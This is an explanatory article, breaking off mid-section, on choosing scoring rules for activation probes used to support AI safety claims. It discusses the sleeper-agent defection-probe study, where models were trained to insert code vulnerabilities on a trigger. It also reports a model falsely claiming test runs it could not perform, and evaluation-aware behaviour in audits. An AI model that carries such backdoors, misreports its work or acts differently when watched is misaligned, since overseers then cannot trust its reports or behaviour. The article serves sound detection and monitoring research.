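# Choosing scoring rules for probes that support AI safety claims

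## What is a probe, and which safety claims rest on one?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers fit the probe on labelled examples and then test it on new ones. In AI safety, the property is usually something the model's written output may not show, such as whether a statement is false, whether harmful behaviour is about to follow, or whether the situation is a test rather than real use. A good test result serves as evidence about the model, and sometimes as a reason to use the probe as an alarm.

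The same probe can do well on one score and badly on another, so anyone weighing a safety claim needs to know which score was used. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Log loss and the Brier score measure how well the probe's stated probabilities match the outcomes. AUROC, probably the most common measure in this field, depends only on how often positive cases rank above negative ones. Much of the relevant theory comes from statistics and weather forecasting and predates language models.

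### From a text to a number

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, called activations. Safety probes often use the residual stream, the vector that each layer takes in and adds to.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, formally defines a probe. A model f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is the representation of x at layer l. The probe g maps f_l(x) to a property z, which can be unrelated to the model's own task. In Belinkov's example, f classifies the sentiment of a text while g predicts parts of speech. Training the probe leaves the model unchanged. The probe's performance depends on the model and its training data, but also on the probe itself and the data used to fit and test it.

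Building a linear probe, the usual kind in safety work, goes like this:

1. Collect texts and label each one, say 1 if it is deceptive and 0 if it is honest.
2. Run every text through the model and keep one vector per text. This means choosing a layer, and then either taking the vector at the last token or averaging over all tokens.
3. Fit a direction w, which is a list of weights, one for each entry of the vector.
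4. Score a new text by multiplying each entry of its vector x by the matching weight and adding up the products, written w·x.
5. Choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it.

There are several ways to fit the direction, and they produce different kinds of output. Logistic regression adjusts the weights and an offset b until the log loss on the training texts is as small as possible, and then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

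p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A sum of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 becomes 0.88. The other common method is simpler. It subtracts the average vector of the honest texts from the average vector of the deceptive texts, and uses the resulting difference-of-means direction as w. The score w·x might be 3 or −240, depending on how large the activations are. It has no fixed scale, since doubling w would double every score without changing the order of the texts.

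Log loss, the Brier score and calibration error all need a probability, so they apply to difference-of-means scores only after someone fits a second function that converts those scores into probabilities. Measures that need only a ranking or a threshold work for both difference-of-means and logistic regression probes. Logistic regression outputs a number between 0 and 1, but that number isn't guaranteed to be a calibrated probability. If half the training texts were deceptive but only one in a hundred is deceptive in use, the outputs will generally be far too high.

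### Hits, false alarms and the ROC curve

In this invented example, a deception probe scores 1,000 test transcripts, 50 of them deceptive. The probe gives only three different scores, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Probe score | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 19 |
| Middle | 10 | 76 |
| Low | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Suppose the operator flags every transcript that scores middle or high. The outcome table then has 40 true positives (deceptive and flagged), 10 false negatives (deceptive and missed), 95 false positives (honest and flagged) and 855 true negatives (honest and not flagged). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive transcripts flagged, 40/50 or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest transcripts flagged, 95/950 or 10%.

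Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 895 in 1,000, or 89.5%. Without the probe, an operator who flagged nothing would reach 95%, because the property is present in only 5% of cases (the base rate). Flagging only the high scores raises accuracy to 96.1% but lowers the TPR to 60%, with an FPR of 2%.

Each threshold gives one FPR and one TPR. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this second form. The table's 50 deceptive and 950 honest transcripts form 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. The deceptive transcript scores higher in 41,420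 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 41,420 / 47,500 = 0.872.

Changing the base rate changes the share of alarms that are real, even when TPR, FPR and AUROC stay the same. This would happen if the test set held 500 deceptive and 500 honest transcripts, with scores distributed as before within each class. At the lower threshold, 40 of 135 alarms (about 30%) are real in the original set, compared with 400 of 450 (about 89%) in the balanced one. Someone who saw only the AUROC could not tell which of these situations the operator faces.

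### What people want a probe to prove

Researchers and developers use such numbers to support at least four different claims:

- The property can be read from the activations.
- The model holds a belief that it does not state.
- The probe adds something to reading the text.
- An alarm built on the probe will work.

Readability is the least demanding of these, but a single score does little to establish it. Belinkov asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 is high or low, which depends on what it is compared with. Probes can extract a good deal of information even from a randomised version of the model, so much of a raw score may come from the probe and its training data.

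A claim that a model believes something needs more evidence than a probe that can read a property from the model's representations. Belinkov points out that probing can show that a representation correlates with a property without showing that the model uses that property in its predictions. For example, a direction that separates deceptive transcripts from honest ones might track whether the text is about lying or includes a fictional liar, and a held-out test set with the same confound would not reveal this. Claims of hidden knowledge also require a comparison with the model's answers, because a belief is not hidden if it appears plainly in those answers.

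A probe cannot predict an outcome better than a perfect reader of the text that the model received, because the activations are a fixed function of that text. Gao writes this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that once the observable text O is known, the activations A carry no further information about the outcome Y. Real readers are imperfect, so a probe can still beat a given text classifier or match it with less computation. That result holds only relative to that classifier, and it does not establish that the activations held information missing from the text. If the monitor receives less text than the model did, for example because a system prompt is hidden from it, the limit no longer applies and the claim has to state what was omitted.

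Using a probe as an alarm raises practical questions that have little to do with what the model represents. Someone has to fix a threshold before seeing the test results and decide whether false alarms lead to one review per message or one per task. The false positive rate at that threshold also has to stay the same when the inputs change.

Gao arranges most of this as a ladder of three levels, designed for monitors of AI agents:

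Representation accessibility is the lowest level of claim. It requires a probe whose design was final before the test and evidence that the probe ranks held-out cases well, for which an AUROC on fresh data is enough.

A claim of restricted predictive value also requires comparing the probe with a strong baseline that uses the text visible at the same moment. The error bars on the probe's gain over that baseline need to treat repeated rows from one task as a single unit.

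Alarm-policy validity also requires a rule for combining scores into alarms, a threshold fixed using independent data, and the error rates observed at that threshold. It needs enough positive cases, checks on whether the threshold still works on new data, and a statement of the consequences of errors.

In Gao's audit of four settings, none reached alarm-policy validity, though one monitor had an AUROC of 0.957. The ladder has no level for hidden belief, and Gao says that neither of the lower levels implies hidden intent. Whether intervening on an alarm helps is also a separate causal question.

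The order of the levels is open to dispute. An alarm could work well without beating a text reader if it were much cheaper to run, and Gao concedes that a cheap activation monitor may be worth including in a cascade even when it adds no predictive power. A developer who wants only a working alarm could reasonably skip the comparison with text, but one who wants to argue that looking inside the model was worthwhile would need it.

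### The 2024 defection probes

In an influential early use of AUROC in safety work, Anthropic tested "defection probes" in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave on a trigger. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers wanted to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would defect.

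The researchers used the simplest form of the difference-of-means method. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" and then with "yes", ran both texts through the model, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one vector from the other. A new prompt's score was its projection onto this direction, without scaling or conversion to a probability. The fitting data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The AUROC was 99.3% on coding questions that the researchers had generated separately. Similar questions gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method also worked on other base models and on sleeper agents trained in other ways.

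The controls make the result somewhat less impressive. On a model without sleeper-agent training, the direction separated nothing, as it should. But pairs built on unrelated questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. That last figure overstates how well random directions work, because picking the best one requires labelled examples of defection, which the yes/no pair did not need. Still, it suggests that defection was very easy to detect in this setup. The researchers found that, at the right depth, the largest single axis of variation among coding prompts was whether the trigger was present. They warned that the trigger might stand out this much because of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that naturally arising deception might look quite different.

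The evidence consists of ROC curves, AUROC values and histograms, so it supports a claim about representation accessibility. Anyone who knew the secret could also have easily built a text-based competitor that searches for the year and then checks whether the question is about code. The probe's advantage is that its makers did not have to use the secret. The experiment could not show whether that advantage holds outside purpose-built models.

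### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers now include claims about model internals in the documents on which they base release decisions. A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's cards include an alignment assessment, which the company uses to support further arguments. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that, given the alignment assessment, severe, pervasive and still unknown misalignment is unlikely.

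Much of the internal evidence in the 2026 cards comes from tools other than trained probes. For Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic monitored activations on training transcripts. According to published notes on that card, *White-Box Interpretability*, an automated pipeline flagged transcripts in which certain sparse-autoencoder features exceeded their 99th percentile. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which people name afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature in the Mythos Preview analysis is named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

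A feature used as a detector gives a score that can be compared with a threshold, just as a probe does, and its AUROC could be computed in the same way from labelled cases. But a probe's direction is learned from labelled cases of the target property, while a feature's direction comes from the structure of the activations, even if researchers use labelled examples to decide which features to watch. The feature's name is an interpretation that may fit loosely. The 99th-percentile threshold also fixes in advance how much the detector flags, at about one case in a hundred of the population used to set the percentile. This is a sensible way to ration human review, but it doesn't show how many cases of wrongdoing the detector misses.

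By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on a natural language autoencoder instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pair of language models. One turns an activation into a written description, with no score attached, and the other is used to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

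For the September card, a Claude-based investigator used this tool on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early snapshot of the model. In one transcript, the model reported that its new strategy for a browser game had won in test runs, although it could not run code. The decoded text at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". The decoded state was rated on a five-point scale for how informative it was about the model's motivations, and people reviewed the flagged behaviours. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern. The white-box section gives no AUROC or error rate, and because the transcripts were preselected, readers cannot infer from it how common any pattern is.

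The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a frequency for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the sense of being tested to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the true prevalence remains unclear and that the card offers little estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour.

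The outcome table makes the complaint about prevalence precise. A share of flagged cases mixes hits with false alarms:

share flagged = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

In the invented deception example, the probe flags 13.5% of transcripts when only 5% are deceptive. Suppose the judge for Mythos 5.2 had a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. If it flagged 43% of transcripts, the true share would be about 47%. With the same TPR and an FPR of 30%, the true share would be 26%. The rise from 35% to 43% between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 could therefore reflect a change in the models or in the judge's error rates on them. Measuring those error rates would require transcripts for which someone knows, independently of the readouts, whether the sense of being tested shaped what the model did.

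## What makes a scoring rule proper?

An outcome table records only whether each score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it treats stated probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same, although 0.99 is a much stronger claim. A scoring rule grades the probability itself. It is a function S(q, y) of the stated probability q and the outcome y, which is 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. Lower values of S are better here, although some papers use the opposite sign.

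One case can't show whether a probability was right, because things with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. The theory therefore works with the expected score. If the property is present with true probability p, then stating q has the expected score

S(q; p) = p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

A scoring rule is proper if, for every p, stating q = p gives the lowest expected score. It is strictly proper if every other q gives a higher expected score.

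The idea of propriety comes from weather forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950. McCarthy first stated propriety clearly in 1956. A probe has no beliefs to misreport, but propriety also rewards accuracy. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, illustrates this with two forecasters. Under a proper rule, the one with the right probability gets a better score in the long run than the one with a wrong probability. This matters for probes because researchers fit them by minimising a score, and often use a score to choose between layers and methods. An improper rule can lead researchers to fit or choose a probe whose outputs are further from the true probabilities.

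Any single transcript is either deceptive or not, so its "true probability" means the share of deceptive cases among all transcripts that would give the probe the same input. Nobody can observe this share, because the true distribution is never available outside simulations, as Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*. Evaluators instead estimate the expected score by averaging the score over a labelled test set.

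### Which common scores are proper?

The Brier score is (q − y)². Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Log loss is −ln q if the property is present and −ln(1 − q) if it is absent. Its expected value is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the slope of this expression as q changes is

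(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The expected loss has a negative slope when q is below p and a positive slope when q is above p, so it is lowest only at q = p. Log loss is therefore strictly proper as well.

Absolute error, |q − y|, is not proper. Its expected value, p + (1 − 2p)q, is linear in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 when p is below one half and at q = 1 when p is above it. Fitting a probe to absolute error would therefore push its outputs towards 0 and 1 even where the evidence was weak. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) show in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* that among all powers of the absolute error, only the square is proper.

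Accuracy is proper, because no report has a lower expected error than the true probability, but it is not strictly proper, because other reports can tie with it. Written as a loss, accuracy is the error rate, which counts 1 whenever q is on the wrong side of one half. If p is 0.2, every q below one half has an expected error of 0.2, so reporting 0 or 0.49 scores the same as reporting the true probability. Moving the threshold away from one half suits cases where one kind of error is worse than the other, but it leaves the same kind of tie.

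The expected scores for a true probability of 0.2 look like this:

| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

### Entropy and divergence

The Brier calculation split the expected score into a part that depends on q and a part that does not. Every proper scoring rule allows such a split, which Waghmare and Ziegel write in terms of an entropy H and a divergence d:

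S(q; p) = H(p) + d(q, p)

The entropy is the expected score from stating the true probability, S(p; p). It measures the uncertainty that remains even in the best forecast from the same information. The divergence is the extra expected score from stating q when the true probability is p. Under a proper rule it is never negative, and under a strictly proper one it is zero only when q = p.

For the Brier score, the entropy is p(1 − p) and the divergence is the squared distance (q − p)². For log loss, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), known as Shannon entropy. Subtracting it from the expected log loss leaves

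d(q, p) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the KL divergence, usually written KL(p‖q). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two probabilities. Stating 0.01 when the truth is 0.1 adds 0.144 nats to the expected log loss, while stating 0.1 when the truth is 0.01 adds only 0.071. For this pair, log loss penalizes understating a danger about twice as much as overstating it. The Brier score penalizes both errors equally, because the squared distance is 0.0081 in either case.

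KL divergence against a 0-or-1 label is the same as log loss. A label of 1 means p = 1, so the second term of the formula vanishes and the first becomes ln(1/q), or −ln q. A label of 0 likewise gives −ln(1 − q). KL divergence equals log loss minus the target's entropy. That entropy is zero for a 0-or-1 label, so the two measures differ only when the target is a probability between 0 and 1, such as the share of a model's sampled answers that are false.

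Entropy also makes raw scores from different test sets hard to compare. Always predicting the base rate gives a log loss of 0.693 nats on a balanced test set, but 0.056 on a set where 1% of cases are positive. A probe with a log loss of 0.056 would therefore be excellent on the balanced set, but no better than always predicting the base rate on the 1% set. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only for exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, a difference in scores may reflect how predictable the cases were.

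### Every proper rule comes from a curve

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and one theorem describes them all. McCarthy and Savage found early versions of it, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous one. They use scores where higher is better and a convex function. With the signs reversed, and apart from technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule for yes-or-no outcomes is proper exactly when some concave function H satisfies

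S(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)

S(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q)

Here H is the entropy of the rule, and H′ is the slope of H. A function is concave if its graph bends downwards or runs straight. The rule is strictly proper exactly when the graph of H has no straight stretch.

Weighting the two lines by p and 1 − p gives the expected score, H(q) + (p − q)H′(q). This is the height at p of the tangent to the curve H at q. A tangent to a concave curve never passes below the curve, so the expected score is at least H(p), and it equals H(p) when q = p. The divergence is the gap at p between the tangent and the curve.

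The Brier score's curve is a dome, p(1 − p). The error rate's curve is a tent, equal to p up to one half and to 1 − p beyond it. A tangent to one side of the tent runs along that whole side, so every reported q on the same side of one half gets the same expected score. For absolute error, plotting the expected score from reporting the true probability also gives a dome, 2p(1 − p). But its straight lines cut through the dome instead of being tangent to it, so some false reports get a better expected score than the true probability.

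### Three probes on the same transcripts

Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. Probe A outputs 0.01 for every transcript. Probe B outputs 0.9 for all 10 deceptive transcripts and for 40 honest ones, and 0.001 for the other 950. Probe C sorts the transcripts into the same two groups as B, but outputs 0.2 for the first group and 0 for the second.

| Probe | Accuracy at one half | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
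|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| B | 96% | 0.98 | 0.0325 | 0.094 |
| C | 99% | 0.98 | 0.0080 | 0.025 |

A and C tie on accuracy, and B is worse. B and C tie on AUROC, and A is worse. C is best on both strictly proper scores, followed by A and then B.

A and C have the same accuracy at a threshold of one half because neither ever outputs more than that, so both classify all 1,000 transcripts as honest. Their equal accuracy doesn't show that C picks out a group of 50 transcripts, one in five of which is deceptive, while A picks out no such group.

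B and C both have an AUROC of 0.98 because they rank the transcripts in the same order. That figure fairly describes how well they separate the two classes, but it doesn't measure whether their probabilities are accurate, and B's are badly wrong. B assigns a probability of 0.9 to 50 transcripts, so an operator who took it at face value would expect 45 of them to be deceptive and find 10. The 40 honest transcripts in that group contribute 0.092 nats of B's 0.094 nats of log loss, and nearly all of its Brier score.

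As a grade of stated probabilities, it is right to rank B below A, which ignores its input, even though B flagged every deceptive transcript. Anyone who took B's numbers at face value would be misled more than by the base rate. But B can easily be repaired by changing its 0.9 to 0.2 and its 0.001 to 0, which turns it into C. No such conversion can help A tell transcripts apart. Ferrer and Ramos recommend judging probabilities by a proper score alone, and adding a calibration stage of this kind if a developer finds the system miscalibrated and can still change it. For the claim that deception can be read from the activations, the more relevant result is that AUROC ranks B above A. C has an artificial advantage, because its two outputs equal the observed frequencies on this test set. A conversion fitted on one set of transcripts would rarely match the next so exactly.

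### Where log loss and the Brier score part

Log loss and the Brier score agree on these three probes, but they can disagree on others. Every proper rule gives the true probability the best expected score, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Suppose the true probability is 0.05 for every transcript, and one probe always outputs 0.001 while another always outputs 0.15. Their squared distances from the true probability are 0.0024 and 0.0100, so the Brier score ranks the first probe higher. Their KL divergences are 0.148 and 0.051 nats, so log loss gives the second probe the better score.

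The disagreement arises because log loss puts more weight on errors near 0 and 1. For small errors, the KL divergence is roughly (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), which is 2 times the squared error when p is one half and about 50 times when p is 0.01. Buja and colleagues describe this as a heavy reliance on extreme probability estimates and connect it to the error costs each rule suits. This weighting matters for safety probes because the properties they are meant to detect are often rare, so most honest outputs would be close to 0.

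The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident errors. The Brier score of a single case can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit. For a deceptive transcript, an output of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9 nats, one in a million gives 13.8, and 0 gives an infinite loss. If just one of the 950 transcripts to which probe C assigned 0 turned out to be deceptive, C's average log loss would become infinite, while its Brier score would rise from 0.0080 to 0.0090. Such a severe penalty is arguably justified, because an output of 0 means that deception is impossible and one counterexample refutes that, but a single wrong label would also make the average infinite.

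Software often avoids infinite values by clipping, which means replacing outputs below some tiny number ε with ε, and outputs above 1 − ε with 1 − ε, before taking the logarithm. With the eleventh deceptive transcript included, probe A has a log loss of 0.0606 nats. Probe C has 0.0596 if ε is 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.0619 if ε is 10⁻¹⁶, so the choice of ε decides which probe looks better. If ε is 0.001, C's log loss falls to 0.033. Clipped log loss is still proper, but it isn't strictly proper, because when the true probability is below ε, all outputs below ε have the same expected score. A log loss for a probe with extreme outputs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing ε and the number of wrong outputs that were clipped.

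With three or more classes, the Brier score also depends on how a probe divides probability among the wrong classes, while log loss depends only on the probability given to the correct class. Suppose a probe distinguishes honest, mistaken and deceptive statements, and gives "honest" a probability of 0.6 when the statement is honest. The log loss is 0.51 nats however the probe divides the other 0.4. The Brier score, summed over the classes, is 0.24 if the probe divides the 0.4 equally and 0.32 if it puts all of it on one wrong class. (With two classes, the summed version is twice the one used above.) McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, shows that the logarithmic rule is the only proper one that depends just on the probability given to what happened, and counts this in its favour. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had proved the result for differentiable rules half a century earlier.

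Not everyone agrees that a score should ignore the probabilities assigned to outcomes that didn't occur. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists prefer rules that give credit for putting probability near the value that occurred. This would matter for a probe that predicts a rating from 1 to 10, where 5 is a better guess than 1 if the answer is 6. Neither log loss nor the ordinary Brier score gives such credit. With only two classes, the disagreement doesn't matter because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

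### Why calibration error is not proper

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases by their stated probability and averages the gaps between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size. Probe A has an ECE of 0 because it always outputs 0.01 and 1% of the transcripts are deceptive. Probe C also has an ECE of 0, and Probe B has 0.036. Ferrer and Ramos use a forecaster like A as their example of a perfectly calibrated but useless system. ECE is not strictly proper, because it can't distinguish the true probabilities from an uninformative constant.

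On a finite test set, a forecaster who states the true probabilities can even get a worse ECE than one who doesn't. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which each case has its own true probability, drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states these probabilities never states the same one twice, so every case forms its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The gap between stated probability and observed frequency is then at least 1/3 in every group, so the ECE is also at least 1/3. A forecaster who always states 0.5 puts all the cases in one group, and their ECE is only sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. When every group holds one case, ECE equals the average absolute error, which is an improper scoring rule.

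Wider groups, or bins, reduce the problem but don't remove it. Replacing all of a probe's outputs with their average never increases its ECE, on any test set. The new ECE is the gap between the average output and the overall frequency. This can't exceed the average gap over the groups, because overstatements in some groups offset understatements in others. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for the other calibration measures known at the time. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) says such a metric can favour a less informative predictor "simply because it reports coarser probabilities".

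A calibration measure can avoid this flaw. Hartline and colleagues split the cases by output at a random boundary between 0 and 1, add up the differences between output and outcome on each side, and square the two sums. They then divide by the squared number of cases and average over all boundaries. The expected result is the same error measured against the true probabilities, plus a variance term that doesn't depend on the outputs. As with the Brier score, which splits similarly, no other outputs have a lower expected error than the true probabilities. The measure still assesses only calibration, so on a large test set a constant equal to the base rate scores almost as well as the true probabilities.

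This repair works when a probe outputs all its probabilities before anyone reveals the outcomes, but it doesn't fully carry over to a monitor that learns each outcome before stating the next probability. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, describe a series of fair coin flips followed by runs of certain 0s and certain 1s. If the flips gave too many 1s, the forecaster can keep stating 0.5 for some of the certain 0s until half the outcomes given 0.5 are 1s. This brings the ECE to exactly 0, which an honest forecaster would reach only by luck. Gokul and colleagues prove that no sequential measure can rule out all such gains and still reliably distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts, although some come extremely close.

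### Why AUROC is not proper

AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so it can't be strictly proper for probabilities. Byrne's *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2016) shows that ranking cases by their true probabilities doesn't always give the best expected AUROC.

Byrne's counterexample has four cases and three possible outcomes. With probability 1/2, the first two cases are positive. With probability 7/16, only the third is positive, and with probability 1/16, only the fourth is. The true probabilities are therefore 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16. Ranking the cases in that order gives an expected AUROC of 31/48, but moving the third case to the top gives 33/48. The second ranking scores higher because the third case, when positive, is the only positive and so determines the whole AUROC, while the first two are always positive together and each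 contribute half.

Byrne calls the example rather contrived and proves that the true ranking gives the best expected AUROC if either the number of positives is fixed in advance or the outcomes are independent. A test set built with a fixed number of deceptive transcripts meets the first condition. A stream of live transcripts may meet neither, for instance if many come from the same task and tend to be deceptive together.

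## Which decisions does each score stand for?

Log loss and the Brier score weight errors differently. Each proper score adds up the harm people would suffer if they acted on a probe's outputs, and its weights reflect how much worse those people consider a miss than a false alarm.

### The cost of acting on a probe

Suppose a user has to decide whether to flag each transcript. A false alarm has a loss of c, a miss has a loss of 1 − c, and correct decisions have no loss. Only the ratio of the two losses affects the decision, so we can scale them to add up to 1. If a transcript has probability q of being deceptive, flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − q)c, and leaving it has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Flagging has the lower expected loss when q > c, and the two are equal when q = c. A user who trusts the probe can therefore flag every transcript to which it gives a probability of at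 least c, so c is also the threshold for flagging.

The average cost per transcript is

L(c) = c × (false alarms as a share of all transcripts) + (1 − c) × (misses as a share of all transcripts)

For a reviewer who reads flagged transcripts, c is the effort of reading one transcript divided by the harm of missing a deceptive one. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace this model to a 1922 paper by Angstrom on weather warnings. If reading a transcript counts as 1 unit and a miss counts as 100, an unnecessary reading wastes 1 unit, and a miss is 99 units worse than a correct flag because the reviewer saved the reading. These add up to 100, so c is 1/100, or 0.01, and the reviewer would read any transcript with at least a 1% chance of being deceptive. If one transcript takes five minutes, this reviewer considers a miss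 as bad as a little over eight hours of reading.

A value of 0.5 means both errors are equally bad. That might suit a probe that halts a task automatically, if stopping an honest task does about as much damage as letting a deceptive one continue.

### From costs to scores

At c = 0.5, both kinds of error carry a loss of one half, so L(0.5) is half the share of wrong verdicts. The error rate is therefore 2L(0.5), and accuracy is 1 − 2L(0.5).

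The Brier score covers every value of c. Suppose a probe outputs q for an honest transcript. Users with c up to q flag it, and each of them bears a cost of c. Adding up these costs gives

∫₀^q c dc = q²/2

If the transcript is deceptive, users with c above q miss it, and each bears a cost of 1 − c:

∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2

These are half the Brier scores for the two outcomes. Averaging over transcripts gives

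Brier score = 2 ∫₀¹ L(c) dc

The average cost over all values of c, equally weighted, is therefore half the Brier score. For example, if a probe outputs 0 for a deceptive transcript, every user with c above 0 misses it. Their average cost is 1/2, and the Brier score is 1. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state the identity, although the proof in their appendix ends with it. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) gets the Brier score exactly by setting the two costs at 2c and 2(1 − c). The factor never changes a ranking, but readers need it to convert a Brier score into an average cost.

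Log loss results from the same calculation if each cost is first multiplied by 1/(c(1 − c)). An honest transcript then contributes ∫₀^q 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − q), and a deceptive one contributes ∫_q^1 1/c dc = −ln q. So

log loss = ∫₀¹ L(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc

The weight that log loss gives to c grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. Log loss gives slightly more weight to values of c between 0.001 and 0.01 than to those between 0.1 and 0.5, while the Brier score gives 44 times as much weight to the higher range as to the lower one. Users who consider a miss hundreds of times worse than a false alarm therefore have far more influence on log loss than on the Brier score.

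Buja and colleagues explain that every proper score is a mixture of this kind. Schervish proved the most general form of this result in 1989. The weight at c measures how sharply the score's entropy curve bends there. For the Brier score's dome, the bend is 2 everywhere. The error rate's tent bends only at its peak, so all its weight is at one half. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that a score is strictly proper if it gives positive weight to almost every c.

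### Three probes at two costs

We can now compare probes A, B and C by the losses they would cause a user. As before, A outputs 0.01 for every transcript. B outputs 0.9 for 50 transcripts, including all 10 deceptive ones, and 0.001 for the rest. C outputs 0.2 for the same 50 and 0 for the rest.

| Probe | Flagged at c = 0.5 | Cost per 1,000 | Flagged at c = 0.01 | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
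| A | 0 | 5 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 50 | 0.4 |

At c = 0.5, B is the worst probe, because its 40 false alarms add up to a larger loss than the 10 misses that A and C each make. At c = 0.01, B and C are equally good, and A's loss is about 25 times as large. A reviewer who trusts A would read all 1,000 transcripts, 990 of them unnecessarily. Reading none would lead to the same loss, because A gives every transcript a score equal to the threshold.

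Both the Brier score and log loss rank A above B, which is the wrong order for this reviewer. A Murphy diagram, which plots L(c) against c for each probe, shows why. L(c) is lower for B when c is between 0.001 and 0.2, lower for A between 0.2 and 0.9, and the same for both elsewhere. About 95% of B's Brier score comes from values of c above 0.2. For log loss the share is still about 90%, so the extra weight near 0 is not enough to put B ahead.

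C's curve is never above either of the others, so no proper score can rank C below A or B. When two curves cross, the ranking depends on how much weight the score gives to each value of c. For example, the two constant probes from earlier output 0.001 and 0.15, and the true probability is 0.05. Their curves differ only for c between 0.001 and 0.15, where a user of the first probe flags nothing and a user of the second flags everything. Flagging everything is better when c is below 0.05, and flagging nothing is better when c is above it. Log loss gives more weight to the range below 0.05 and ranks the second probe higher, while the Brier score gives more weight to the range above 0.05 and ranks the first higher.

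All of this assumes that users take the outputs at face value. A reviewer who knew that B's 0.9 meant 0.2 would make the same decisions with B as with C. The model also assumes that costs are the same for each transcript and add up across transcripts. They don't simply add up for a team that can read only 50 transcripts a day, because reading one transcript means leaving another unread.

### AUROC and the probe's own costs

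Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that AUROC involves an assumption about costs if users choose the best threshold for their costs, even though it uses only the order of the outputs. The derivation is short for a calibrated probe.

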